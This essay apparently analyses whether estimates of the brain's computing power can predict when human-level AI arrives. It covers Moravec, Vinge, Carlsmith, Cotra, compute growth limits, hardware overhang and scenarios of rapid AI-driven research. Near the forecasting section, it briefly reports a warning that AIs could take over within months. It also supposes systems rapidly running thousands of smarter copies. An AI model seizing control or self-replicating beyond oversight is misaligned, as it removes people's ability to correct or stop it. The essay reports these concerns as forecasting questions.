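AI Impacts put the requirement at 4 × 10^9 to 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar, and what was available in 2017 at 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^10. If a dollar bought 16% more each year, the two would match sometime between 2003 and 2058. When AI Impacts used the whole spread of likely values instead of the end points, the later date became 2039. When it included a much wider set of brain estimates, the range became 1986 to 2116. AI Impacts concluded that the world was already well into the period when it most expected human-level hardware. That may be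 right, but a window that could be 130 years wide gives little reason to expect any particular development this year.

Vinge gave a narrower range, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. His dates are close to those from an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, where most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032.

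The match is odd, because Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and involve many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. The range for AI should therefore end later than the range for parity, but it ends two years earlier. This may be partly because Vinge counted other routes to superhuman intelligence, such as close links between people and computers.

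One dissenting minority at the workshop thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, and that computers might be ten orders of magnitude short. The fastest machine on the first TOP500 list of supercomputers, in June 1993, did about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so the two minorities' estimates for the brain were roughly 10^14 and 10^21 FLOP/s. These are close to Carlsmith's and Dettmers's figures, so three decades of neuroscience have hardly narrowed the range.

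Vinge thought that if the gap was ten orders of magnitude, there might never be a singularity. In that scenario, chips would become too complicated to design, so hardware would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". The range window would then have closed before hardware reached the top of the range. But hardware kept improving. The New Carlisle data centre does about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the TOP500 list measures 64-bit arithmetic.

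### A window from 2031 to 2033

*AI timelines on the precipice*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gives a range of only two years. It starts with two published estimates of how many logical operations the brain's energy could pay for, 2 × 10^22 and 10^23 a second. It then divides them by 409, its estimate of how many such operations it takes to add two 32-bit numbers:

2 × 10^22 ÷ 409 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and 10^23 ÷ 409 ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

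A separate estimate of 7 × 10^19 falls between them. It comes from a theory in which each word's meaning depends on its links with every other word. If the fastest supercomputers keep improving at their past rate, they will pass these figures between 2031 and 2033, which the essay calls "a very neat window".

The window is neat only because the calculation treats upper bounds as requirements. The essay describes all three figures as guesses at the most the brain could be computing. A true upper bound gives a date by which the hardware should certainly be sufficient, so 2031 to 2033 would be the end of the window, and the hardware could have become sufficient decades earlier.

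The energy figures also look too high. If each logical operation erases one bit, 10^23 operations a second would take at least 300 watts, fifteen times what the brain uses. The essay also extends the trend for conventional supercomputers, but New Carlisle's AI chips, using 8-bit arithmetic, already reach seven times the essay's highest figure.

The essay gives a much later date, 2077, for ordinary machine-learning hardware, which it puts four orders of magnitude behind the top supercomputers. That doesn't fit its other dates, which imply a fourfold increase in two years, from 5 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^20. At that rate, an increase of four orders of magnitude takes about thirteen years, which gives a date in the mid-2040s. Four orders of magnitude is also roughly the gap between a supercomputer and a single chip, but AI companies train on hundreds of thousands of chips together.

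The essay argues that parity with the brain wouldn't automatically produce human-level AI, because current language models can't fully replace people until someone works out how to make them keep learning.

### How much of the range a large machine covers

A probability curve is a better way to describe hardware that is partway through a range. Suppose that the computing power needed has a median of 10^15 FLOP/s and a 10% chance of being above 10^21. These numbers are a simple version of Carlsmith's conclusions. Suppose also that the exponent follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The top tenth of a normal distribution begins 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation is

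(21 − 15) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 4.7 powers of ten.

The curve then gives the chance that a machine of any size has enough computing power.

| Machine | Chance that it is enough | Added by ten times more hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 33% | 8% |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 50% | 8% |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 67% | 7% |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 80% | 5% |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 90% | 3% |

Machines in the last row exist or are nearly finished. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the data centre built for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, at about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2026, using 16-bit numbers. A machine that size has passed 90% of the curve, and one ten times larger would add only about 3 percentage points. If the largest machines grow 2.5-fold a year, as fast as sales of AI computing power, a tenfold increase will take two and a half years, so better hardware adds only a little over one percentage point a year.

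Carlsmith didn't specify the shape of the curve, so the normal distribution is an assumption. It leaves about a 7% chance that the requirement is above 7 × 10^21, which is hard to believe given the brain's energy supply. If the curve stopped there, only about 3% of it would be above 10^21, and further hardware growth could contribute even less. The curve also covers only the arithmetic needed to run a human-level system, not memory or training.

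### When only a discovery is missing

The discovery window stays open until someone finds the software, which could happen next month or in 2080. "At any time" means only that the available hardware is already sufficient.

According to *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, the discovery would change machine learning overnight and start a race to superintelligence as soon as it became public. The essay argues that the brains of mice and people don't differ much in basic design, so language should be easy for anyone who already has an artificial mouse brain. If the new method ran efficiently on ordinary chips, a small group could build the first superintelligence. If it needed a lot of hardware, governments might be able to keep it to themselves, as they do with nuclear weapons. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes a common worry that, with such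 a "hardware overhang", people could run the new software almost immediately on chips all over the world.

No AI can yet do all the intellectual work that people can. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026), the careers charity 80,000 Hours reports that AI has solved hundreds of important mathematical problems and found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, but judges it to be further from human level in most other fields. The implications depend on how quickly software follows hardware.

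Suppose that the software for human-level AI arrives as soon as the hardware is large enough. If any existing machine were large enough, human-level AI would already be here. Since it isn't, the requirement must be above 10^21, in the 10% of the curve that hardware hasn't reached. Half of that 10% lies above 5 × 10^22, a level the largest machines would reach in about four years if they grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. So anyone who believes that software follows immediately has to conclude that today's hardware is not enough, which contradicts the claim that the window is open.

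Grace made the same inference in 2015. She converted Moravec's estimate to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, computing power that then cost around $3 an hour. She wrote that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". AI Impacts likewise treats the absence of human-level AI as some evidence against the importance of hardware.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Imagine someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that software comes at once and that it comes after an unknown delay. If it comes at once, there is only a 10% chance of having a 10^21 machine and no human-level AI. If there is a delay, suppose there is an 80% chance that it would still be going on. The chance of having no human-level AI is then

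10% + 90% × 80% = 82%,

where the first 10% is the chance that the hardware isn't enough anyway. The person's belief that software comes at once should fall from 50% to 10 ÷ (10 + 82), or about 11%. Their belief that the hardware suffices should fall much less, from 90% to 78%. The missing AI is mainly evidence about software.

Now suppose that the delay is real but nobody knows how long it is. The chance of human-level AI in the coming year is then

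chance that the hardware suffices × chance of finding the software that year if it does.

If the second number, for the software search, is 2%, the forecast is 1.8% for a 10^21 machine and 1.9% for a machine ten times larger. If it is 20%, the forecasts are 18% and 19%. Ten times more hardware barely changes the forecast, while uncertainty about the search for software changes it by a factor of ten. Estimates of the brain's computing power provide no information about that search.

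Therefore, the more confident someone is that the hardware suffices, the less they can use hardware to predict the date. In 1993, Vinge could reasonably use the hardware trend to predict a date because computers were still far short of most estimates. The trend is of little use for this once computers have passed nearly all of them.

A lower estimate of the brain's requirement can even make human-level AI look further off. Under a crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of a success in the next year, after *n* years without one, is 1 ÷ (n + 2). If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, people have had sufficient hardware for at least nine years, and the rule gives a chance of one in 11, or 9%. If 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s is enough, Japan's Earth Simulator already had it in 2004, and 22 years without success give one in 24, or 4%. Neither percentage is a serious forecast, because the rule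 treats every year alike and doesn't account for the enormous growth of AI research. But the direction of the change is right, because if the requirement is very low, the hardware has been sufficient for a long time and something else must have been holding AI back.

These calculations assume that extra hardware doesn't help people find the software, but it may help a great deal. Dettmers reports that Kurzweil allowed extra time for software because people could develop it only once they had fast computers. As an example, Dettmers cites ideas from the 1990s that became practical only when researchers began using GPUs. If software progresses this way, hardware still matters after parity, and the relevant quantity is how much computing power researchers have for training and experiments.

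### Why computing power should stop growing so fast

The growth window depends on that quantity, not on any estimate of the brain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly compares individual machines. The cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 did about 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the Abilene machine is about 150 times as fast, an increase of roughly 3.5 times a year.

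Much of this growth comes from changes that people can make only once, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024. As *Summary of Situational Awareness* explains, developers got large gains by moving from general-purpose processors to GPUs and from 64-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Once these switches are complete, hardware will improve at its usual rate again. Spending on AI also can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, and the easiest improvements to algorithms may soon be gone.

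Chip production is a more specific limit. The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than chip production as a whole because manufacturers have switched capacity from other products, such as mobile phones. AI chips now take up around half of the most advanced capacity, so their share can only double once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks that ASML at full stretch might allow only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total computing power grows by

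1.2 × 1.3 ≈ 1.56,

or a little over 50% a year. Electricity could be another obstacle. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of America's electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would take at least 40%, unless the chips became more efficient.

Larger projects also take longer. A developer can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately, but it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five years to build an advanced chip factory. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Investors will probably want to see a return on one project before they pay for a much larger one, so longer lead times slow the growth in scale. If the trend at the time of Epoch AI's estimate continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of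 computing hardware around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

These limits aren't fixed. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects normally take a year or more. If AI earned trillions of dollars, companies could pay two or three times as much for electricity and finance many more chip factories. There are few signs of a slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that OpenAI's internal forecast implies data-centre power growing by about 2.5 times a year until the end of 2027, down from three times a year. Computing capacity can grow faster than data-centre power, because each new generation of chips does more work for the same power. A slowdown around 2030 seems likely, but the date could easily be off by several years.

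### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would slow AI progress. It measures progress with METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute grows half as fast, both sources of progress slow down, and the time horizon grows half as fast too.

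They then put OpenAI's spending forecasts into the model. In the resulting projection, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the earlier trend suggested. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the required progress would come after the slowdown.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose members use the same methods but different amounts of training compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the model predicts, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. They don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families.

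The model fits more recent progress less well. It relies on a time horizon that doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, the length of the coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete now doubles every four months, although growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed from its peak. Something besides compute seems to be speeding up progress, so a slowdown in compute might have less effect than the model predicts.

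### Whether the chance per year is highest now

80,000 Hours argues that if AI can't contribute substantially to AI research by about 2028 to 2032, the chance of reaching that point in any one year will fall a great deal. It estimates that the amount of computation has grown fourfold a year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold, so "effective compute", the product of the two, has grown twelvefold a year, or about 1.1 powers of ten. If, for example, each power of ten brought a 10% chance of human-level AI, the chance would be about 11% a year. If growth in both compute and the research workforce slows sharply, 80,000 Hours thinks two years' progress could take five to seven years, which would lower the chance to 3% or 4% a year.

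The growth window's reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is easy to overstate. If each power of ten brought only a 1% chance of transformative AI, the present would still be the most likely time, but the chance would be about 1% a year. Because the argument only compares one year with another, 80,000 Hours has to judge how close current systems are to get an actual probability. It very roughly gives 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower arrival before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and warns that these figures can change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

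The growth window also doesn't combine well with the discovery window. Fast growth in computing power matters most if human-level AI needs more of it than people have yet used. If existing machines are already large enough and only one insight is missing, a slowdown in that growth in 2030 should make little difference, because people could have the insight just as easily in 2035. Someone who uses both arguments needs to explain what the additional compute is for. The obvious answer is training, but that would mean the discovery window doesn't open just because machines match the compute the brain uses to run.

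AI research done by AI could also keep the growth window open. 80,000 Hours describes a feedback loop that might produce three to five years of progress in less than one, even without much new hardware. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that progress in algorithms depends on compute and not on the number of human or AI researchers.

Forecasters now pay close attention to evidence about such a loop. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many of them reconsidered their predicted dates in November 2026, after METR published a report on AI research and development. Christiano, who had helped Carlsmith estimate the brain's computing power, warned that AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

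## Whether enough hardware means the software will soon follow

If existing machines already have enough computing power and memory, the date of human-level AI depends on how long people take to find the software. Premise 5 is that it won't take long. People who accept it generally think better hardware leads to better software. They point to the history of AI research, the success of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), and evolution, which produced the brain's design without any understanding of it.

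### Computer power as the pacing factor

In 1990, after more than thirty years of research, AI programs could still do very little. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) blamed the computers they ran on. Computers had become about 100,000 times as powerful since 1960, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions a second. The first AI laboratories had used some of the largest machines available. As funding shrank and more groups had to share it, researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. By 1990, a 1-MIPS computer cost only $1,000, and researchers had no need for anything cheaper. The power available to each program then doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Machines began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country.

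Chess programs had avoided the freeze because computer companies lent their developers powerful machines for the publicity. The programs went from playing atrociously in 1958 to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec attributed this improvement to "a handful of good ideas" and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. The contrast with the rest of AI is good evidence that hardware mattered, but a chess program can use extra speed directly, by looking further ahead.

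In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson thought Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers, he said, had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they expected progress there to depend on faster computers. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Moravec had not shown that they were wrong. In the same exchange, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch brought up Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second but achieved little.

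Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and takes both terabytes of knowledge and trillions of operations a second. This answer looks better now than it did in 1998, because computing power has turned out to be one way of overcoming a lack of knowledge. Developers had enough computing power to train language models on much of the text on the internet, and the models acquired a huge amount of knowledge that nobody had to write down as rules.

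Hanson also asked whether, if computing power determines how fast AI advances, it would make sense to fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which the money saved by firing researchers buys better computers for those who remain. It starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer, and assumes that human-level AI takes 10^8 MIPS. The price of computing power halves every year, so the standard computer reaches that level after about twenty doublings.

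| Researchers | Power of each one's computer | Human-level AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Standard | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 times standard | Year 19 |
| 125 | 8 times standard | Year 17 |
| 10 | 100 times standard | Year 14 |

Moravec didn't believe the last row. He thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in fourteen years, because many discoveries depend on luck, which "depends on having enough lottery tickets". But in that case the pace of progress also depends on the number of researchers. Hanson pointed out that the model leaves out how quickly a given number of people with given machines make progress. If any number of people could work at once without getting in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research, wait for cheap hardware, and then hire millions of researchers on the same day. That seems unlikely to work, since discoveries build on earlier ones.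 The model also assumes that human-level AI takes 10^8 MIPS, so it can't test whether matching the brain is the right threshold.

### Cruder methods and more experiments

Faster computers can reduce how much insight programmers need. Moravec gives the example of programs that read printed text. With 10 MIPS computers, programmers had to hand-design detectors for the parts of each letter. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

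The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network on two gaming GPUs and won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The basic design dated from the 1980s, but for over twenty years people lacked the hardware to make it work well. The winning network also needed more than a million labelled photographs and some recent improvements in training, so GPUs were not the only thing missing.

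Hardware has also been available before people knew how to use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about AI risk since the 1990s, gives the example of Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 combined the predictions of 107 separate models. A team with that much computing power could have trained one large network instead, but people didn't yet know how to get better results that way. At the time, making a network wider didn't help much, and networks with many layers didn't train properly.

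Better hardware may also lead to better algorithms by allowing more experiments. Hanson has argued that this is the most plausible reason algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates in several fields. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that computing power for experiments limits how much AI companies' researchers can discover. Its very rough guess is that an AI company uses only 10% of its computing power for experiments, 60% to serve customers and 30% to train the next model.

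All this gives good reason to expect software to improve as hardware does, but no reason to expect a sudden advance when hardware matches the brain. The two gaming GPUs of 2012 together performed about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly 300 times less than Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for the brain. The cluster that trained GPT-4 performed 7.2 × 10^18, which is 7,200 times Carlsmith's estimate. Deep learning had important successes with hardware well below and well above that estimate, and no sudden advance seems to have happened in between.

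### What evolution found without understanding it

Moravec assumed that engineers could reach human-level AI by trial and error, because evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including all the failures. Evolution also worked in small steps, each useful in itself. A human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's, so the last of these steps may not have needed any fundamentally new design.

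Even if a million computers each ran one experiment every second, 10^18 experiments would still take about 32,000 years. Engineers therefore have to search far more efficiently than evolution did, and they can, because they can plan ahead, copy working parts from one design to another, and take hints from biology. Moravec thought that information technology was repeating the evolution of nervous systems about ten million times faster, which would compress 400 million years into forty. But machines haven't followed evolution's order. They beat people at chess long before they could cross a cluttered room as well as a mouse, so progress along evolution's route is a poor measure of how far they still have to go.

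A better argument from evolution is that the brain's design can't be too complicated. Moravec notes that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so most of the wiring must come from general rules and learning. Even so, a few billion bits is several hundred megabytes, which is a lot of software if much of it matters.

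The essay *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* guesses that the brain's main learning method would fit into a handful of scientific papers about as long and complex as Einstein's from 1905. The essay calls this "just gut instinct" and says that if the guess is wrong, nobody will build superintelligence by 2121. So even someone confident about the hardware can't rule out a wait of a century. Evolution shows that the software is possible, but it took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

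### Using more hardware to make up for worse software

Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, argues that people can often make up for a lack of hardware with better software, or the reverse. For example, the Go program FatMan needed 1,024 simulations to play as well as MoGo, a stronger program, did with 64, though each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computation. Forecasts based on the brain often treat hardware and software as separate requirements instead, so that human-level AI arrives when people have enough of both.

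Many combinations of hardware and software quality are just good enough for human-level intelligence. The human brain is one, and engineers may reach another. They will need less computing power than a brain if their software is better than evolution's, and more if it is worse.

Chess shows how large the trade can be. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second, and Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each. That gives

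2 × 10^8 × 16,000 ≈ 3 × 10^12 instructions per second,

or 3 million MIPS. *Measuring hardware overhang* calculates that Stockfish, a modern chess program, reaches the same playing strength on a 486 PC from 1994. That PC's processor ran at 100 megahertz and completed at most about one instruction per tick, so it did no more than 100 MIPS. By this measure, better software replaced 30,000 times as much hardware.

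The factor of 30,000 probably overstates the contribution of software alone. Deep Blue used chips designed for chess, and Moravec's figure is the computing power an ordinary computer would need to imitate them. *Measuring hardware overhang* finds that newer chess programs need about a hundredth of the computing power that older ones do, a reduction equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.

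Desktop computers in 1994 were therefore already powerful enough for world-champion chess, but nobody had written the program. Three years later, Deep Blue reached that level using far more computing power than necessary. This counts against premise 5, because programmers took many years to write software that could have run on the 486. It also suggests that the first human-level AI may be inefficient and need much more computing power than a brain has.

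The chess result also weakens Moravec's check on his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the 10^8 MIPS he thought the brain had. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which seemed to confirm the estimate. But the 486 that ran Stockfish had only about 100 MIPS, roughly what Moravec estimated for a housefly, so the same reasoning would make Kasparov's efficiency one millionth.

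In one respect, though, chess supports Moravec. Neural-network chess programs lose more of their strength on slow hardware than traditional ones do, so some kinds of better software are useful only once computers are fast. People might not have bothered to develop such software earlier.

Suppose the brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s. If the first successful software for human-level AI is a thousand times less efficient than the brain, it needs 10^18 FLOP/s, which about 222 B200s can provide with 8-bit numbers for $1,900 an hour. If it is a thousand times more efficient, it needs 10^12 FLOP/s, less than the two gaming GPUs of 2012 could provide. The two requirements differ by a factor of a million, and computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year takes fifteen years to increase that much.

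The date when computers match the brain is a useful guide to when human-level AI will arrive if even large improvements in software save little hardware, because most plausible designs then need about the same amount. If small improvements save a lot of hardware, the date is of very little use. Grace knew of no strong evidence for either case, and thought that matching the brain made human-level AI only moderately more likely around that time. The amount of hardware saved by better chess software suggests that the date is not a very good guide, though general intelligence may not work like chess.

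### Yudkowsky's comparison with energy

In 2021, Yudkowsky argued that estimates of the brain's computing power are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He wrote the argument as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, from Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020, when Cotra was modelling how much computing power training would take. He says the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge. In his view, Moravec had a good graph of the available computing power but knew almost nothing about the other two factors.

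The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky thinks that predicting it from the brain's FLOP/s is the same mistake. The prediction from watts looks silly because people know how differently bodies and chips use energy. They don't know how the brain uses computation, or how the first human-level AI will, so they don't notice that the two probably differ just as much.

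One difference between brains and computers is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can do the work of many slow components in turn, as Aspden pointed out, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough engineer could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses.

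A game console is a simpler example of how much the method matters. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes a programmer who tried to make a PC imitate a 1990 Super Nintendo exactly. The console ran at about 3 megahertz, but the programmer struggled to get the imitation to run at full speed on a PC a thousand times as fast. In the 1990s, less faithful imitations had run most of the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs.

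The obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that the computing power estimated for the brain can be enough for an AI without being exactly what the AI will need, as with the bricks in Carlsmith's bridge. The comparison with energy is a little unfair, because estimates like Carlsmith's convert what the brain does into computer operations, whereas 20 watts is what the brain consumes. A fairer comparison would use the electricity a chip needs to do 10^15 FLOP/s. If four programs running at that speed share a B200, each uses about 450 watts, which is a sensible estimate of the power that would be enough.

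But neither figure can be turned into a date. A requirement of 450 watts doesn't mean that human-level AI should have arrived with the first 450-watt power supply, nor does a requirement of 10^15 FLOP/s mean that it should have arrived with the DGX-1. Each figure is an estimate of what would suffice for the right program, but the date depends on the first program that people manage to write. In Yudkowsky's imaginary conversation, Open Philanthropy suggests that its estimate is at least a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the method Open Philanthropy has in mind would work at all. So the objection doesn't refute premise 3, but it seriously weakens premise 5.

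Yudkowsky's own expectations have had mixed success. He suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, even if developers scaled it up to the size of a brain. Language models have since improved well beyond GPT-3, partly because developers changed how they train them, but also because they used far more computing power. This counts in Moravec's favour. But Yudkowsky had also warned that new methods would upset any forecast based on the methods of 2020. His hypothetical example was "mixture of experts", in which only part of a network works on each input. He doubted that it would lead anywhere, but developers now use it widely.

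### Birds and aircraft

Flight is the best-known case of engineers matching something that had already evolved. George Cayley worked out the basic design of the aeroplane, with fixed wings and a separate source of thrust, around 1800. But steam engines were too heavy, and it took about a century to develop an engine light enough for powered flight. Practical petrol engines appeared in the 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. If flight is a fair guide, software may follow within a couple of decades of adequate hardware.

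The end of the story is less favourable to premise 5. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that produced about 52 horsepower. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 and weighed only slightly less. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December, and the Wrights flew nine days later. They had spent years learning to control gliders, had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and had worked out how to design an efficient propeller. Adequate power was necessary, but once several people had it, the one with the most was not the first to fly.

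Measuring a bird could have shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible and roughly how much power it took, but not when people would learn to control an aircraft. Birds would also have been a poor guide to how much fuel aircraft would use. A bar-tailed godwit can fly more than 11,000 kilometres without stopping, using only the fat it carries, while an airliner burns tonnes of fuel over the same distance. Aircraft also became useful without being able to land on a branch or repair their own wings, as birds can.

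There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this example. People remember flight because it succeeded, and may forget the natural abilities that engineers have failed to copy. Also, a pilot who crashes knows at once that something is wrong, whereas AI researchers may not know which missing ability to look for.

### What a hardware overhang would mean

If the software comes long after the hardware, it may spread quickly. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. People could then go from one system to many almost at once. If the software comes first, the earliest systems are expensive and stay rare until hardware gets cheaper.

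People use the term "compute overhang" in several ways. *Taboo "compute overhang"* distinguishes two situations that could exist before anyone builds human-level AI. In the first, current methods would be enough with an effort smaller than the Manhattan Project. In the second, current methods are not enough, but there are important insights left to discover. The second is much closer to the singularity window.

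Training can create an overhang by itself. In the earlier example, the thousand computers that finished a brain's training in eleven days could then run a thousand copies of that brain. According to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024), the hardware that trains a human-level language model could run about a million copies of it at once.

Some people cite the overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly. They say that if the smartest systems always need most of the world's computing power, no single discovery can suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI's Sam Altman made this case in 2023, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But according to the supplement, even a system that filled much of the world's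 hardware might discover how to run a thousand smarter ones on the same chips. It adds that Altman then rushed to build far more hardware, which makes an overhang larger. Byrnes thinks the argument comes too late, because if a gaming PC is enough, the overhang already exists.

A hardware overhang affects how fast things change after the necessary software is discovered. It is little help in predicting when that discovery will happen, except that cheap hardware lets more people look for the software.

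### A brain in a box in a basement

Byrnes developed this possibility in a 2025 essay, using the phrase "brain in a box in a basement". He expects the most powerful AI to come from a new method, closer to how the human brain learns, rather than from larger language models. A small team could develop it with relatively little hardware. At first the results would look unimpressive. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further work. A team of ten could do 30 person-years of work in three years, and a team of a hundred in under four months.

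Byrnes thinks the change could be this abrupt because such a system would have to figure out everything from its own experience. It would be of little use until it was good at that, and by then it might be close to overtaking people. Language models, by contrast, can be useful long before they can work things out for themselves, because they learn by imitating what people have written. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* had already argued that a start-up or university group could make the discovery, since people do many more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones.

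This is the purest case of the discovery window, and it depends on three guesses: that Byrnes's low estimate of the hardware is right, that the missing method is simple enough for a small team to find, and that the team finds it before someone reaches transformative AI another way. The brain is good evidence that some such method exists. But neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century without finding it, and Byrnes's argument is no particular reason to expect them to find it in the next five years.

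The main alternative to this scenario is that the spare hardware is already in use. When language models took off, companies could draw on chips designed for video games, factories that could switch to new designs, and huge amounts of digital text. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that the world's AI computing capacity then grew a thousandfold in about three and a half years from the start of 2022. That growth did not prevent the rental shortage of early 2026. On this view, people found a crude method that improved with more hardware instead of waiting for a brain-like one, much as Deep Blue beat Kasparov without an efficient chess program. The next step would then be gradual, because each better model has to compete for chips that are already in use.

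That reply is strong against the idea of vast unused capacity, but weaker against Byrnes's argument. If someone discovered a method that got a hundred times as much out of each chip, companies would have good reason to stop running their old models and switch. Chips in AI data centres would be easier to convert than gaming PCs were in 2012. A team that needed only a few GPUs wouldn't have to wait for access to a data centre.

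Language models could also shorten the search for the missing software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research by itself, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. That would drive the feedback loop that 80,000 Hours describes, in which AI improves quickly without much new hardware. This is probably the best current argument for premise 5, because it replaces a wait for someone's insight with a search that more hardware can speed up. But it relies on what AI can already do in research and doesn't depend on estimates of the brain's computing power.

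The search would still have to compete for hardware. Inference Magazine points out that a company can't use the same chips to run AI researchers and test their ideas at the same time. If the AIs' ideas were no better than those of the company's best people, it might do best to use all its chips for experiments.

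## How much computing power it takes to train such a system

Training produces software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so developers can use compute and data in place of insight. If this works for human-level AI too, forecasters can estimate how much compute training will take and when somebody will be able to afford it, instead of guessing when someone will have the missing idea.

The hardware argument is therefore stronger when it is about training, but training requires far more than a machine that does 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra's 2020 report gives the most detailed estimate. It uses several "biological anchors", which are quantities taken from the brain, a human life or evolution.

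### From the brain's speed to a training total

Cotra raises Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^16, because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. This is the rate for a system working at human speed. A system in training may run much faster, so she counts in "subjective seconds", the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second.

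The next step is to work out how many parameters such a system would have. An ordinary network does between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs. To match the speed of human speech, typing and reactions, it would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second:

10^16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters.

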